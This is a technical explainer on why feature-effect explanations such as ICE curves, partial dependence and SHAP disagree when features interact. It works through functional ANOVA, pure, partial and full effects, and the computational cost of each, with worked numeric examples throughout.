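# Why feature-effect explanations disagree when features interact: full, partial and pure effects compared

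## Feature effects, interactions and what it means for explanations to disagree

A feature effect is the change in a trained machine-learning model's prediction that comes from changing one of its inputs, which are called features. If the model predicts house prices, for example, its features might be floor area, number of rooms and age of the building. Methods for computing feature effects exist because many useful models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated to read the effects from directly. Some methods return a number for each feature, and others return a curve. Two methods can give quite different results on the same model and data, so that a feature has no effect by one method and a large effect by the other.

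Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, trace disagreements between explanations to two choices. The first is how much of a joint effect to credit to each feature when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The second is which values to put in for the features not under study. Two methods that make either choice differently can disagree even when neither contains an error.

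A trained model is a function that takes values x₁, …, x_d for its d features and returns a prediction F(x₁, …, x_d). A feature effect describes this function and does not necessarily describe the world. For example, a model may predict lower prices for older houses whether or not age actually lowers prices.

### ICE curves and partial dependence curves

The most direct way to see what a feature does to one prediction is to take an observation, change that feature, leave everything else alone and recompute. Do this over a range of values and the results form a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced it as the individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve. For observation i and the first feature it is

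ICEᵢ(v) = F(v, the other features of observation i),

where v runs over the values of interest. The partial dependence curve, or PD curve, is older (the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed it in 2001) and is simply the average of the ICE curves over all n observations:

PD(v) = [ICE₁(v) + ICE₂(v) + … + ICEₙ(v)] / n.

An ICE curve is a local explanation because it concerns one observation, while a PD curve is global because it describes how the model behaves across all the data.

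One example is the model F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with three observations: A with (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1), B with (0, 0) and C with (1, 1). Each observation's curve for x₁ shows how F changes as x₁ varies and x₂ stays at that observation's value.

| Curve | Formula | at x₁ = 0 | at x₁ = 1 | at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE for A (x₂ = −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ICE for B (x₂ = 0) | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ICE for C (x₂ = 1) | 2x₁ + 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
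| PD (average) | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

x₁ has no effect on the prediction for A, while each unit of x₁ adds 2 to the prediction for C. The PD curve rises by 1 per unit, which matches the effect for B but is wrong for A and C if read as a statement about individuals.

The mismatch can be much worse. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome falls by 5 per unit of a feature X₂ when a third feature X₃ is negative, and rises by 5 per unit when X₃ is zero or more. About half the observations lie on each side, so the slopes cancel when averaged. They fitted a boosted-tree model to these data. The model's PD curve for X₂ was essentially flat, while its ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

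They found the same pattern in data from a real depression trial, with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model's PD curve for treatment was flat, but the ICE curves crossed. Switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score on the Hamilton depression scale by between −3 and +3 points, a range that matters clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones. The flat curve is correct as an average, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that treatment makes no difference to the model's predictions.

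### Interactions

The product term x₁x₂ sets A, B and C apart in the small example. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) say that two features interact if the change in F from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. Adding 1 to x₁ adds 1 + x₂ to the prediction, so x₁ and x₂ interact. If F is smooth, we can test for an interaction by differentiating F once with respect to each of the two features. The features interact if the square of the result has a positive average over the data. In the example, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so this average is positive.

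If x₁ interacts with nothing, F splits into two pieces, only one of which involves x₁:

F(x) = g(x₁) + h(all the other features).

Such a function is additive in x₁. Its ICE curves for x₁ are parallel because they all have the shape of g, and h only shifts each one up or down by a constant. Curves that cross or fan out are evidence of an interaction in the model. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a PD curve alone cannot provide this evidence, because parallel curves and curves with very different shapes can have the same average. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day has one pattern of effects on working days and another on days off. The PD curve for the hour, averaged over all days, does not show this difference.

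An interaction is a property of the whole function rather than of its individual parts. A tree ensemble can contain many rules that mention both x₁ and x₂ and have little or no interaction between them because, as Friedman and Popescu note, the joint contributions of different rules can cancel in the sum. Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. A model that multiplies two positive features has an interaction, but the logarithm of its prediction has none, and an ordinary logistic regression is additive in log-odds but usually not in probabilities. Three or more features can also interact jointly, beyond any interactions between pairs of them.

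### The functional decomposition

To say how much of a prediction comes from interactions, one first has to separate them from the rest. The functional decomposition, also called functional ANOVA (for analysis of variance), writes the model as a sum:

F(x) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … .

The decomposition has a constant g₀, a main effect for each feature, an interaction term for each pair of features, one for each triple, and so on up to a term that involves every feature. Ten features give 1,024 terms, although in practice many may be zero or close to it.

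Unfortunately the sum alone does not pin the terms down. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can move freely between main effects and interactions without changing a single prediction. The small model shows how:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −1 + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1).

The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has a constant, an interaction and no main effects. Both sides are the same function, so no data about its predictions could favour either reading.

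The usual way to settle the matter is a recursion. To get the term for a group of features S, fix the features in S, average F over all the others, and subtract every term that belongs to a smaller subset of S, including the constant:

g_S(x) = average of F with the features in S fixed − sum of g_T(x) over all smaller subsets T of S.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, note an attractive property of this rule, which is that it brings in no more interaction terms than necessary. A feature that F ignores appears in no term, and an additive F gets a decomposition without interactions. ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence.)

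The recursion is easy to follow on a model with two features and one product,

F = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have means m₁ and m₂.

1. Average over both features. By independence the average of x₁x₂ is m₁m₂, so the constant is g₀ = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + b₁₂m₁m₂.
2. Fix x₁ and average over x₂ alone. This gives b₁x₁ + b₂m₂ + b₁₂m₂x₁, which is the PD curve of x₁. Subtract g₀, and what remains is the main effect g₁ = (b₁ + b₁₂m₂)(x₁ − m₁).
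3. Do the same with the features swapped: g₂ = (b₂ + b₁₂m₁)(x₂ − m₂).
4. Subtract the constant and both main effects from F. Everything cancels except g₁₂ = b₁₂(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂), the interaction.

So the main effect of a feature is its PD curve, shifted vertically to average zero. When the covariance between the features is zero, these are also the terms that Fumagalli and colleagues list for this model when averaging over the population.

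Step 2 implies that the main effect of x₁ depends on the population as well as the model, because its slope is b₁ + b₁₂m₂ and m₂ is the population average of x₂. If b₁ = b₁₂ = 1, the slope is 1 when x₂ averages 0, but 0 when x₂ averages −1. For example, if the three observations had x₂ values of −2, −1 and 0 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the ICE slopes would be −1, 0 and 1, and the PD curve would be flat. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model on different patients and correctly draw different main-effect curves.

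Independence does more than make step 1 easy. It also makes the terms uncorrelated. Each term apart from the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values the others take; average b₁₂(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂) over x₁, for instance, and the answer is zero for every x₂. Now multiply two different terms together and average the product. At least one of the two involves a feature that the other lacks. When the features are independent, one can average over that feature first while the rest stay put, and this already gives zero. The covariance is therefore zero for every pair of terms, and the variances add up. If s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two features, then

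Var(F) = (b₁ + b₁₂m₂)²s₁² + (b₂ + b₁₂m₁)²s₂² + b₁₂²s₁²s₂².

This is where the name ANOVA comes from. The interactions' share of the variance, a tempting measure of how much they matter, also depends on the population. The results below are for all three coefficients and both feature variances equal to 1.

| Means (m₁, m₂) | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Total variance | Interaction's share |
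|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | one third |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | one half |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | all of it |

The function is the same in all three rows, but for the population in the last row, the right decomposition is the rewritten form −1 + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), which has no main effects.

### What counts as disagreement

The phrase "disagreement problem" comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Twenty-one counted different sets of top features as disagreement, 19 counted opposite signs, 18 counted a different order among the top features,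 and 16 counted a different order between particular features they cared about. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Nearly all of them (24) thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they did not treat unequal numbers as disagreement. That is reasonable when the results are in different units, but it is less helpful for finding out why the results differ, because a changed ranking can have several unrelated causes.

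*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations disagree if they differ only because of how they treat interactions or how they fill in the other features. Both must use the same model and data, and both must explain the same thing: single features or groups of them, and either one prediction, the spread of predictions over the data, or the model's accuracy. Feature importance scores across all loan applicants may rank the features differently from an explanation of one applicant's rejection, but this isn't disagreement under the definition, because the scores are global and the explanation is local. Different numbers count as disagreement if both explanations are in the same units.

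Disagreement in this sense need not be a fault in any method. Laberge and colleagues expect it because the methods characterise a model in different ways. They also prove that partial dependence, SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features) and permutation importance (which scores a feature by what happens when its values are shuffled) agree if the model is additive and all three average over the same reference data. So if their local versions disagree when using the same reference data, the model must have interactions. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, by Laberge and Ahmad, extends the result to groups of features, such as patches of an image, where interactions between groups cause the disagreement.

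Two other kinds of difference are easy to confuse with this one. The first is a difference between models. Many datasets can be fitted by a set of models with nearly the same accuracy, called a Rashomon set. According to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), these models often produce conflicting scores for the same features. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) studied PD curves on 35 regression datasets. For each dataset, they automatically trained a batch of models, kept those with an error within 5 percent of the best model's, averaged their PD curves and put a confidence interval around the average. On most datasets, less than 70 percent of the best model's own curve lay inside that interval. On a forest fire dataset, where they kept 21 of 22 models, the figure was 14 percent.

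The coverage figures are low partly because of how coverage is measured. The interval around an average narrows as more models are averaged, so any single curve falls outside it more easily. On the datasets cars and kin8nm, where only two models qualified, coverage was 100 percent. Still, models of near-equal accuracy clearly can use a feature in different ways. When they do, each curve may be right about its own model, and a better explanation method would not make the curves agree.

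The second is sampling noise. A PD curve is an average over the available observations, so another sample would give a slightly different curve. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that the resulting variance at each point of the PD curve is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by n. Centring the ICE curves leaves only differences in shape, which all come from interactions. A centred PD curve for a feature without interactions therefore has no sampling noise of this kind.

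In the small model, the PD slope estimated from a sample is 1 plus the sample's average of x₂. If x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, the slope has a standard error of 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000. Heiß and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with samples of ten to a million observations. For a feature with interactions, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. For one without interactions, it was negligible at every sample size. Retraining the model usually adds more variance than the choice of sample used for averaging. In one of their tests, with 1,250 observations and a boosted-tree model set up to overfit, the PD curve for an interacting feature had a variance of 0.086 over repeated runs. Only 0.003 of that came from the sample used for averaging, and the rest from fitting a new model each time.

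More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't reduce the disagreement between explanations. With a million observations, the ICE slope for x₁ is still 0 for someone with x₂ = −1, and the PD slope is still 1.

### A model with both causes of disagreement

Herbinger and colleagues carry one small model through *GRANITE* in which both causes of disagreement are easy to see:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄.

X₁ has a standard normal distribution. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1, so it tends to be higher when X₃ is 1. The features are otherwise independent.

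Because every feature averages zero, the recursion is simple if one averages over the other features regardless of the values of the fixed ones. The constant is 0, X₁ and X₂ have no main effects, the main effects of X₃ and X₄ are x₃ and 2x₄, and the only interaction is 3x₁x₂. The ICE curves for X₁ are straight lines with slope 3 where X₂ = 1 and slope −3 where X₂ = −1, and their average, the PD curve, is flat. For an observation with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, the product term adds 6 to the prediction, and X₁ may get none, half or all of that 6, depending on the method.

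Explanations of X₄'s effect can also differ, even though X₄ takes part in no interaction, because X₃ and X₄ are dependent and only some methods account for this. The same dependence breaks the variance property. The three non-zero terms 3X₁X₂, X₃ and 2X₄ have variances 9, 1 and 8, which add up to 18, but the variance of f is 22. The missing 4 is twice the covariance between X₃ and 2X₄, and rules for independent features don't determine which of these two terms it should be assigned to.

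## Pure, partial and full effects: three ways to count an interaction

Deciding how much of the 6 from the product 3X₁X₂ belongs to X₁ is like splitting a profit that business partners earned together. Cooperative game theory, which studies such splits, starts from a payoff v(S) for every possible group S of players, the amount that group could earn without the others.

Fumagalli and colleagues carry this over to explanations by treating the features as players. The payoff v(S) is the model's prediction for one observation when only the features in S are known. We compute it by keeping the observation's own values for the features in S and filling in the others, for instance by averaging the prediction over the values they take in the data. Then v(none) is the average prediction and v(all) is the model's prediction for that observation. Different ways of filling in the unknown features give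 different payoffs.

### Three definitions

How much a feature contributes depends on what else is already known when its value arrives. The pure effect of feature i assumes that it comes first, and the full effect assumes that it comes last:

pure effect of i = v(i) − v(none)

full effect of i = v(all) − v(all but i)

The partial effect is an average over every possible order. Reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how much the payoff changes when i's turn comes, and average this change over all d! orders. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The usual formula collects the orders by the group S of features that come before i:

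partial effect of i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i.

The product worth 6 doesn't involve X₃ or X₄. The payoff is 0 when neither X₁ nor X₂ is known, 0 when only one is known (because the other averages zero), and 6 when both are known. X₁ therefore has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 6. It adds 0 if it comes before X₂ and 6 if it comes after, so its partial effect is 3.

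Much of the Shapley value's popularity comes from a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that only one rule meets four requirements:

- The contributions of all features add up to v(all) − v(none).
- A feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same amount.
- The contributions in a sum of two games are the sums of the contributions in each.

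Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaces the second and fourth requirements with a monotonicity condition and reaches the same rule. Under this condition, if a feature's contributions to every group stay the same or rise, its value must not fall.

These theorems are a good argument for using the Shapley value to divide up a prediction, but a weaker one for dividing it up in the first place. Pure and full effects also satisfy Shapley's last three requirements and fail only the one about adding up. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a single feature became unavailable doesn't particularly need numbers that add up.

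### Where the weights 0, 1/k and 1 come from

The Möbius transform splits the payoffs of a game into one piece m(S) for each group of players. The piece for a group is its payoff minus the pieces of all its smaller subgroups, including the empty one. For two features this gives

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none),

which is what the two features add together beyond what they add separately. For a group of any size, the recursion works out to a sum with alternating signs:

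m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

The same recursion defines the functional decomposition, so for a single prediction, m(S) is the decomposition's term for S evaluated at the observation.

The payoff v(S) is the sum of the pieces m(T) over all subsets T of S. A term therefore enters the payoff when the last of its features becomes known, and the three weights follow from this.

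When feature i is added first, it completes only its own main effect, so the pure effect is m(i). When i is added last, the payoff already includes every term without i, so the full effect is the sum of all terms that contain i. In a random order, an interaction among a set S of k features, including i, enters the payoff when the last of the k is added. Each is equally likely to be last, so i completes the interaction in 1/k of the orders and is credited with m(S)/k on average.

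| Effect of feature i | Weight on its main effect | On a pair with i | On a triple with i | On an interaction of k features with i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/k |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Herbinger and colleagues use these weights to prove a theorem about disagreement. Subtract one kind of effect from another, and the main effect cancels because it has weight 1 in both. Terms without i were never there. What remains is

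difference for feature i = sum over all S that contain i and at least one other feature of (difference in weights) × m(S).

An interaction among k features has weight 1 in the gap between the full and pure effects, 1/k in the gap between partial and pure, and (k − 1)/k in the gap between full and partial. The partial effect is therefore exactly halfway between the other two for an interaction between two features, but much closer to the pure effect for an interaction among ten, because it includes only a tenth of that interaction.

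If a model has interactions between pairs of features but none of higher order, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the pure and full effects, and four payoffs are enough to compute it exactly.

The theorem requires both explanations to use the same payoffs. Filling in the unknown features differently changes the terms m(S), including the main effects, so the weights no longer account for the whole difference between the explanations.

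### An example with three features

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the weights with the function

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the features are independent and have standard normal distributions. Each feature averages zero, so any term with an unknown feature drops out of the payoff, and each of the five terms of F is also a term of the decomposition. At the point (1, 1, 1) every term equals 1, and the payoffs are as follows.

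| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The pure effect of feature 1 is 1 − 0 = 1 and its full effect is 5 − 2 = 3. Its partial effect is the average of what it adds across the six orders of the features. Feature 1 adds 1 in both orders where it comes first, 2 when it comes second after feature 2, 1 when it comes second after feature 3, and 3 in both orders where it comes last. The average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 3)/6 = 11/6, which matches the weighted sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

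Now change x₂ to −1. Both interactions become −1 and the effects of feature 1 spread out in the other direction.

| | Pure at (1, 1, 1) | Partial | Full | Pure at (1, −1, 1) | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 11/6 | 3 | 1 | 1/6 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 11/6 | 3 | −1 | −11/6 | −3 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Prediction minus average | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

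At (1, −1, 1), feature 1 raises the prediction by 1 according to its pure effect and lowers it by 1 according to its full effect. Both are correct. If you knew nothing about the observation, your best guess of the model's output would be 0, and learning that x₁ = 1 would raise it to 1. If you already knew that x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1, your best guess would again be 0, but learning that x₁ = 1 would lower it to −1. The partial effect of 1/6 averages over such situations, and it is positive because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones.

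The sums in the table differ because the three methods count each interaction a different number of times. At (1, 1, 1) the prediction is 5 above average. The pure effects leave out both interactions and add up to 3. The full effects count x₁x₂ twice and x₁x₂x₃ three times, so they add up to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Partial effects divide each interaction among its features, so they always add up to the prediction minus its average. When there are interactions, pure and full effects add up to that difference only by coincidence. It would be a mistake to convert the bars in a chart of full effects into percentages of a prediction.

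### When the three effects agree

Suppose the model is additive and we fill in unknown features with fixed baseline values, or with draws that ignore the known features. Revealing feature i then changes only its own term, from its baseline or average value to its actual value. This change doesn't depend on the order in which features are revealed, so the pure, partial and full effects are equal. This is why Laberge and colleagues find that explanations agree on additive models. If the filled-in values depend on the known features, the three effects can differ, because learning one feature also changes the expected values of the features correlated with it. The payoffs can then have interactions that the model does not have.

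Agreement between the three kinds of effect at one point does not prove that the model is additive. In the three-feature example, they are equal for every feature at (1, 0, 1), because both interactions contain x₂ and are therefore zero. Nonzero interactions can also cancel. At (1, 1, −1), x₁x₂ is 1 and x₁x₂x₃ is −1, so feature 1's pure and full effects are both 1. Comparing only those two effects would miss both interactions, but the partial effect is 1 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 7/6.

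When features are independent, agreement between a feature's full and pure effects over the whole population is much better evidence that the feature has no interactions. The terms of the decomposition are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the gap between the two effects is the sum of the variances of all interactions involving that feature. This sum can be zero only if every one of those interactions is zero.

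### Which methods compute which effect

Fumagalli and colleagues sort existing methods by the kind of effect they compute and by how they fill in the unknown features.

| Method | Kind of effect | Unknown features filled in from |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | pure | a fixed baseline |
| PD curve, minus the average prediction | pure | the marginal distribution |
| M-plot, minus the average prediction | pure | the conditional distribution |
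| Baseline SHAP | partial | a fixed baseline |
| Interventional SHAP | partial | the marginal distribution |
| Observational SHAP | partial | the conditional distribution |
| Occlusion | full | a fixed baseline |
| ICE curve, measured from a reference value | full | a fixed baseline |
| PredDiff | full | the conditional distribution |

Occlusion and PredDiff are both common in image classification. Occlusion covers part of the image, for example with a grey patch, and records the change in the prediction. PredDiff does the same but fills that part with values that are plausible given the rest of the image. A PD curve gives a pure effect because its height at v is the payoff when the feature equals v and nothing else is known. On an ICE curve, the full effect is the difference between the observation's actual prediction and the prediction at the reference value. With the same baseline, a feature's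 occlusion score and baseline SHAP value can differ only because of interactions.

Methods based on gradients, which are common for neural networks, fit less neatly. Gradient × input multiplies the slope of the prediction at the observation by the feature's distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients does the same with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the observation. Take F = x₁²x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The prediction is 1, all of it interaction, and the results are:

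| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Like SHAP, integrated gradients divides the interaction among the features, but in proportion to their exponents. Gradient × input gives x₁ twice the whole interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues call "more than full". They also note that their scheme does not fully cover LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions near the observation.

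### Groups of features and interaction scores

A single pixel or gene often means little by itself, so it often makes more sense to measure the effect of a group. The definitions extend to groups if we add all of a group's features at once. The pure joint effect of features 1 and 2 is v(1,2) − v(none), and their full joint effect is v(all) − v(3). At (1, 1, 1) in the three-feature example, these are 3 and 4. If we treat the pair as one player and feature 3 as the other, the pair's Shapley value is 3.5.

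The gap is smaller than for the separate features, whose full effects are 3 each, because the interaction x₁x₂ lies inside the group and all three joint effects count it once. Herbinger and colleagues show that joint effects disagree only because of interactions between features inside the group and features outside it. Here the only such interaction is x₁x₂x₃. Grouping strongly interacting features can therefore remove much of the disagreement, but it no longer gives an effect for each feature.

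We can measure the interaction itself in the same three ways. The pure interaction of features 1 and 2 is m(1,2), which is 1 at (1, 1, 1). The full interaction is their joint surplus when feature 3 is already known, which is v(all) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(3) = 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. It includes the whole triple interaction.

The Shapley interaction value lies between the pure and full effects. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) defines it as the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other feature goes from always missing to always present. In the example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 when feature 2 is always missing and 2.5 when it is always present, so the interaction is 1.5. Interactions among three or more features therefore cause the three counts of a pair's interaction to disagree.

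Several partial indices divide the whole prediction among single features and pairs, but they divide it differently. In the example, two-feature Shapley values (the method *k*-SII with k = 2) give 5/6 to each single feature, 3/2 to the pair 1, 2 and 1/2 to each of the other two pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 1 to each single feature, 4/3 to the pair 1, 2 and 1/3 to each of the other two pairs. Both sets add up to 5. If we allow terms of all sizes, which here means up to triples, both methods return the functional decomposition itself.

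*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a different method, localized CBFI, which separates a feature's standalone effect in one prediction from the part that depends on context. On functions with a known formula, the method was as exact as k-SII. On fitted models, the dedicated interaction indices were slightly more precise at finding which pairs interact, while localized CBFI gave more stable explanations when the background data were resampled.

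### The word "but" in a film review

Fumagalli and colleagues applied all three effects to a small language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model is a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. They treated each word in the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" as a feature and replaced words treated as unknown with the model's mask token, which stands for a missing word. The model scored the full sentence 0.81 and the sentence with every word masked 0.54.

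The pure effect of "enjoyable" was positive, while those of "bad", "acting" and "but" were negative. The partial and full effects of "but" were positive, however, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". The word lowered the model's rating slightly by itself but raised it when placed between a complaint and a compliment, which is also how a human reader would understand it. The partial effects of "bad" and "acting" were still negative but weaker than their pure effects, and most of the full effects were positive.

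For a text like this, the pure effect seems the least useful of the three. It depends on how the model rates a row of masks with one word in it, which has little in common with a review. The model even gives a score of 0.54 to a sentence with no visible words, which is a reason to be cautious about its ratings of masked inputs. This example covers only one short sentence and one model, so it shows that the sign can change but not how often.

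### The cost of computing each effect

Computing a pure or full effect takes two payoffs. One of them is the same for every feature, so computing either kind of effect for all d features takes d + 1 payoffs. Shapley values take up to 2^d, which is about a thousand for ten features and a million for twenty. Each payoff takes one model call with a fixed baseline, but many if it is an average over the data. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 samples per payoff. At that rate, exact Shapley values for one prediction with twenty features would take about 537 million model calls.

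The usual solution is to sample some of the orders. In the three-feature example, the contribution of feature 1 at (1, 1, 1) has a standard deviation of 0.9 across orders, so an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.09. This error also comes from interactions, because in an additive model with baseline or marginal filling, every order gives the same contribution and one is enough.

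*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for some kinds of model, including linear models, Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and decision trees. Nadel and Wettenstein note that exact computation is #P-hard for neural networks in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

Tree ensembles are the most important models for which Shapley values can be computed efficiently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the TreeSHAP algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, TLD² is about 230,000, regardless of the number of features in the dataset.

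Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, shows why trees are much easier. For each leaf, it determines which features must be known or unknown for the prediction to end up there. In their example, a leaf with value 4 requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The patient is 35, with sugar at 60 and cholesterol at 200. The baseline is age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. The prediction reaches the leaf only if age is known (35 instead of 60) and sugar is unknown (80 instead of 60), while cholesterol makes no difference. The leaf therefore contributes 4 to the payoff when age is known and sugar is not, and 0 otherwise.

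| Feature | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sugar | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Cholesterol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff of an ensemble is a sum over leaves, so the effects are too. On a dataset with 3 million rows to explain, 5 million background rows and 127 features, WOODELF computed all Shapley values in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

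In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) extended the algorithm to PD curves and to every interaction term of the decomposition. They tested it on fraud data with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using 100 trees of depth at most 6. Computing PD curves with five points per feature took 14.5 seconds, compared with 58.5 minutes in the standard Python library scikit-learn. Computing all interaction terms for all rows took 275 seconds, and they estimate that the previous best method would have needed 2.9 million years. The algorithm is faster because it goes through the tree path by path. A path of depth 6 involves at most six features, so each leaf contributes to at most 64 terms. Once these terms are computed, the pure, partial and full effects of any feature differ only in the weights used to add them up, so computing all three takes hardly longer than computing one.

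## The same interaction in ICE, partial dependence and SHAP plots

Plotting a feature's effect over a range of values turns the weights 0, 1/2 and 1 into slopes. In the running model, f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, X₁ is a good feature to plot because it appears only in the interaction 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

### Three plots of X₁

At X₁ = v, the ICE curve of an observation has height

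ICE(v) = 3x₂v + x₃ + 2x₄.

The plot therefore has two bundles of parallel lines that cross each other, with slope 3 where X₂ = 1 and −3 where X₂ = −1. The PD curve is flat at zero.

A SHAP dependence plot has one point per observation instead of one curve. Each point's horizontal position is the observation's value of X₁, and its height is the Shapley value of X₁ for that observation. This Shapley value includes half of the interaction between X₁ and X₂, so the height is 1.5x₁x₂. The points lie on two lines through the origin with slopes 1.5 and −1.5.

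Fitted models behave similarly. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger and colleagues simulated 500 observations in which the outcome rises by 3 per unit of X₁ when X₃ is positive and falls by 3 per unit otherwise. They trained a small neural network, which explained 92 to 94 percent of the variance in new data, depending on whether X₁ and X₃ were correlated. When the two features were uncorrelated, the PD curve for X₁ was almost flat, although the ICE curves rose or fell steeply, and the slopes in the SHAP plot were half those of the ICE curves.

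The halved slope is easy to misread. If X₁ goes from 1 to 2 while X₂ stays at 1, the prediction rises by 3, but the SHAP value of X₁ rises by only 1.5. The other 1.5 goes to the SHAP value of X₂, even though X₂ hasn't changed. Someone who wants to know how much a prediction would change if X₁ were one unit higher should therefore look at the ICE curve.

The plots differ for individual observations but have the same average. At every value of X₁, the two SHAP lines average to zero, as do the two bundles of ICE curves after we remove their differences in height. More generally, when the features are independent, the average SHAP value at each feature value equals the PD curve minus the average prediction.

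### Which effect each curve measures

The full effect of X₁ is v(all) − v(all but 1). For an observation with X₁ = x₁, the payoff v(all) is the model's prediction, which is the height of the observation's ICE curve at x₁. The payoff v(all but 1) depends on how we fill in X₁.

Marginal perturbation averages the prediction over the values of X₁ in the data while the other features stay fixed. That is the average height of the same ICE curve, so

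full effect (marginal) = ICE(v) − average of ICE over the values of X₁ = 3x₂v.

Baseline perturbation sets X₁ to a reference value a, which gives another point on the same curve:

full effect (baseline) = ICE(v) − ICE(a) = 3x₂(v − a).

The two full effects are equal if a = 0. If a = −2, an observation with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1 has a full effect of 12 with the baseline and 6 with marginal perturbation.

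The pure effect is the height of the PD curve minus the average prediction, here zero everywhere. People often subtract the PD curve's own average instead, which makes no difference when X₁ is independent of the other features. But suppose X₂ were a standard normal feature with a correlation of 0.5 to X₁. The PD curve would still be flat at zero, but the average prediction would be 1.5, because 3X₁X₂ would average 1.5. The pure effect would be −1.5 at every value of X₁, while a PD curve centred on its own average would stay at zero. The formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues include this constant, which equals the interaction coefficient times the covariance of the two features and shifts the curve without changing its shape.

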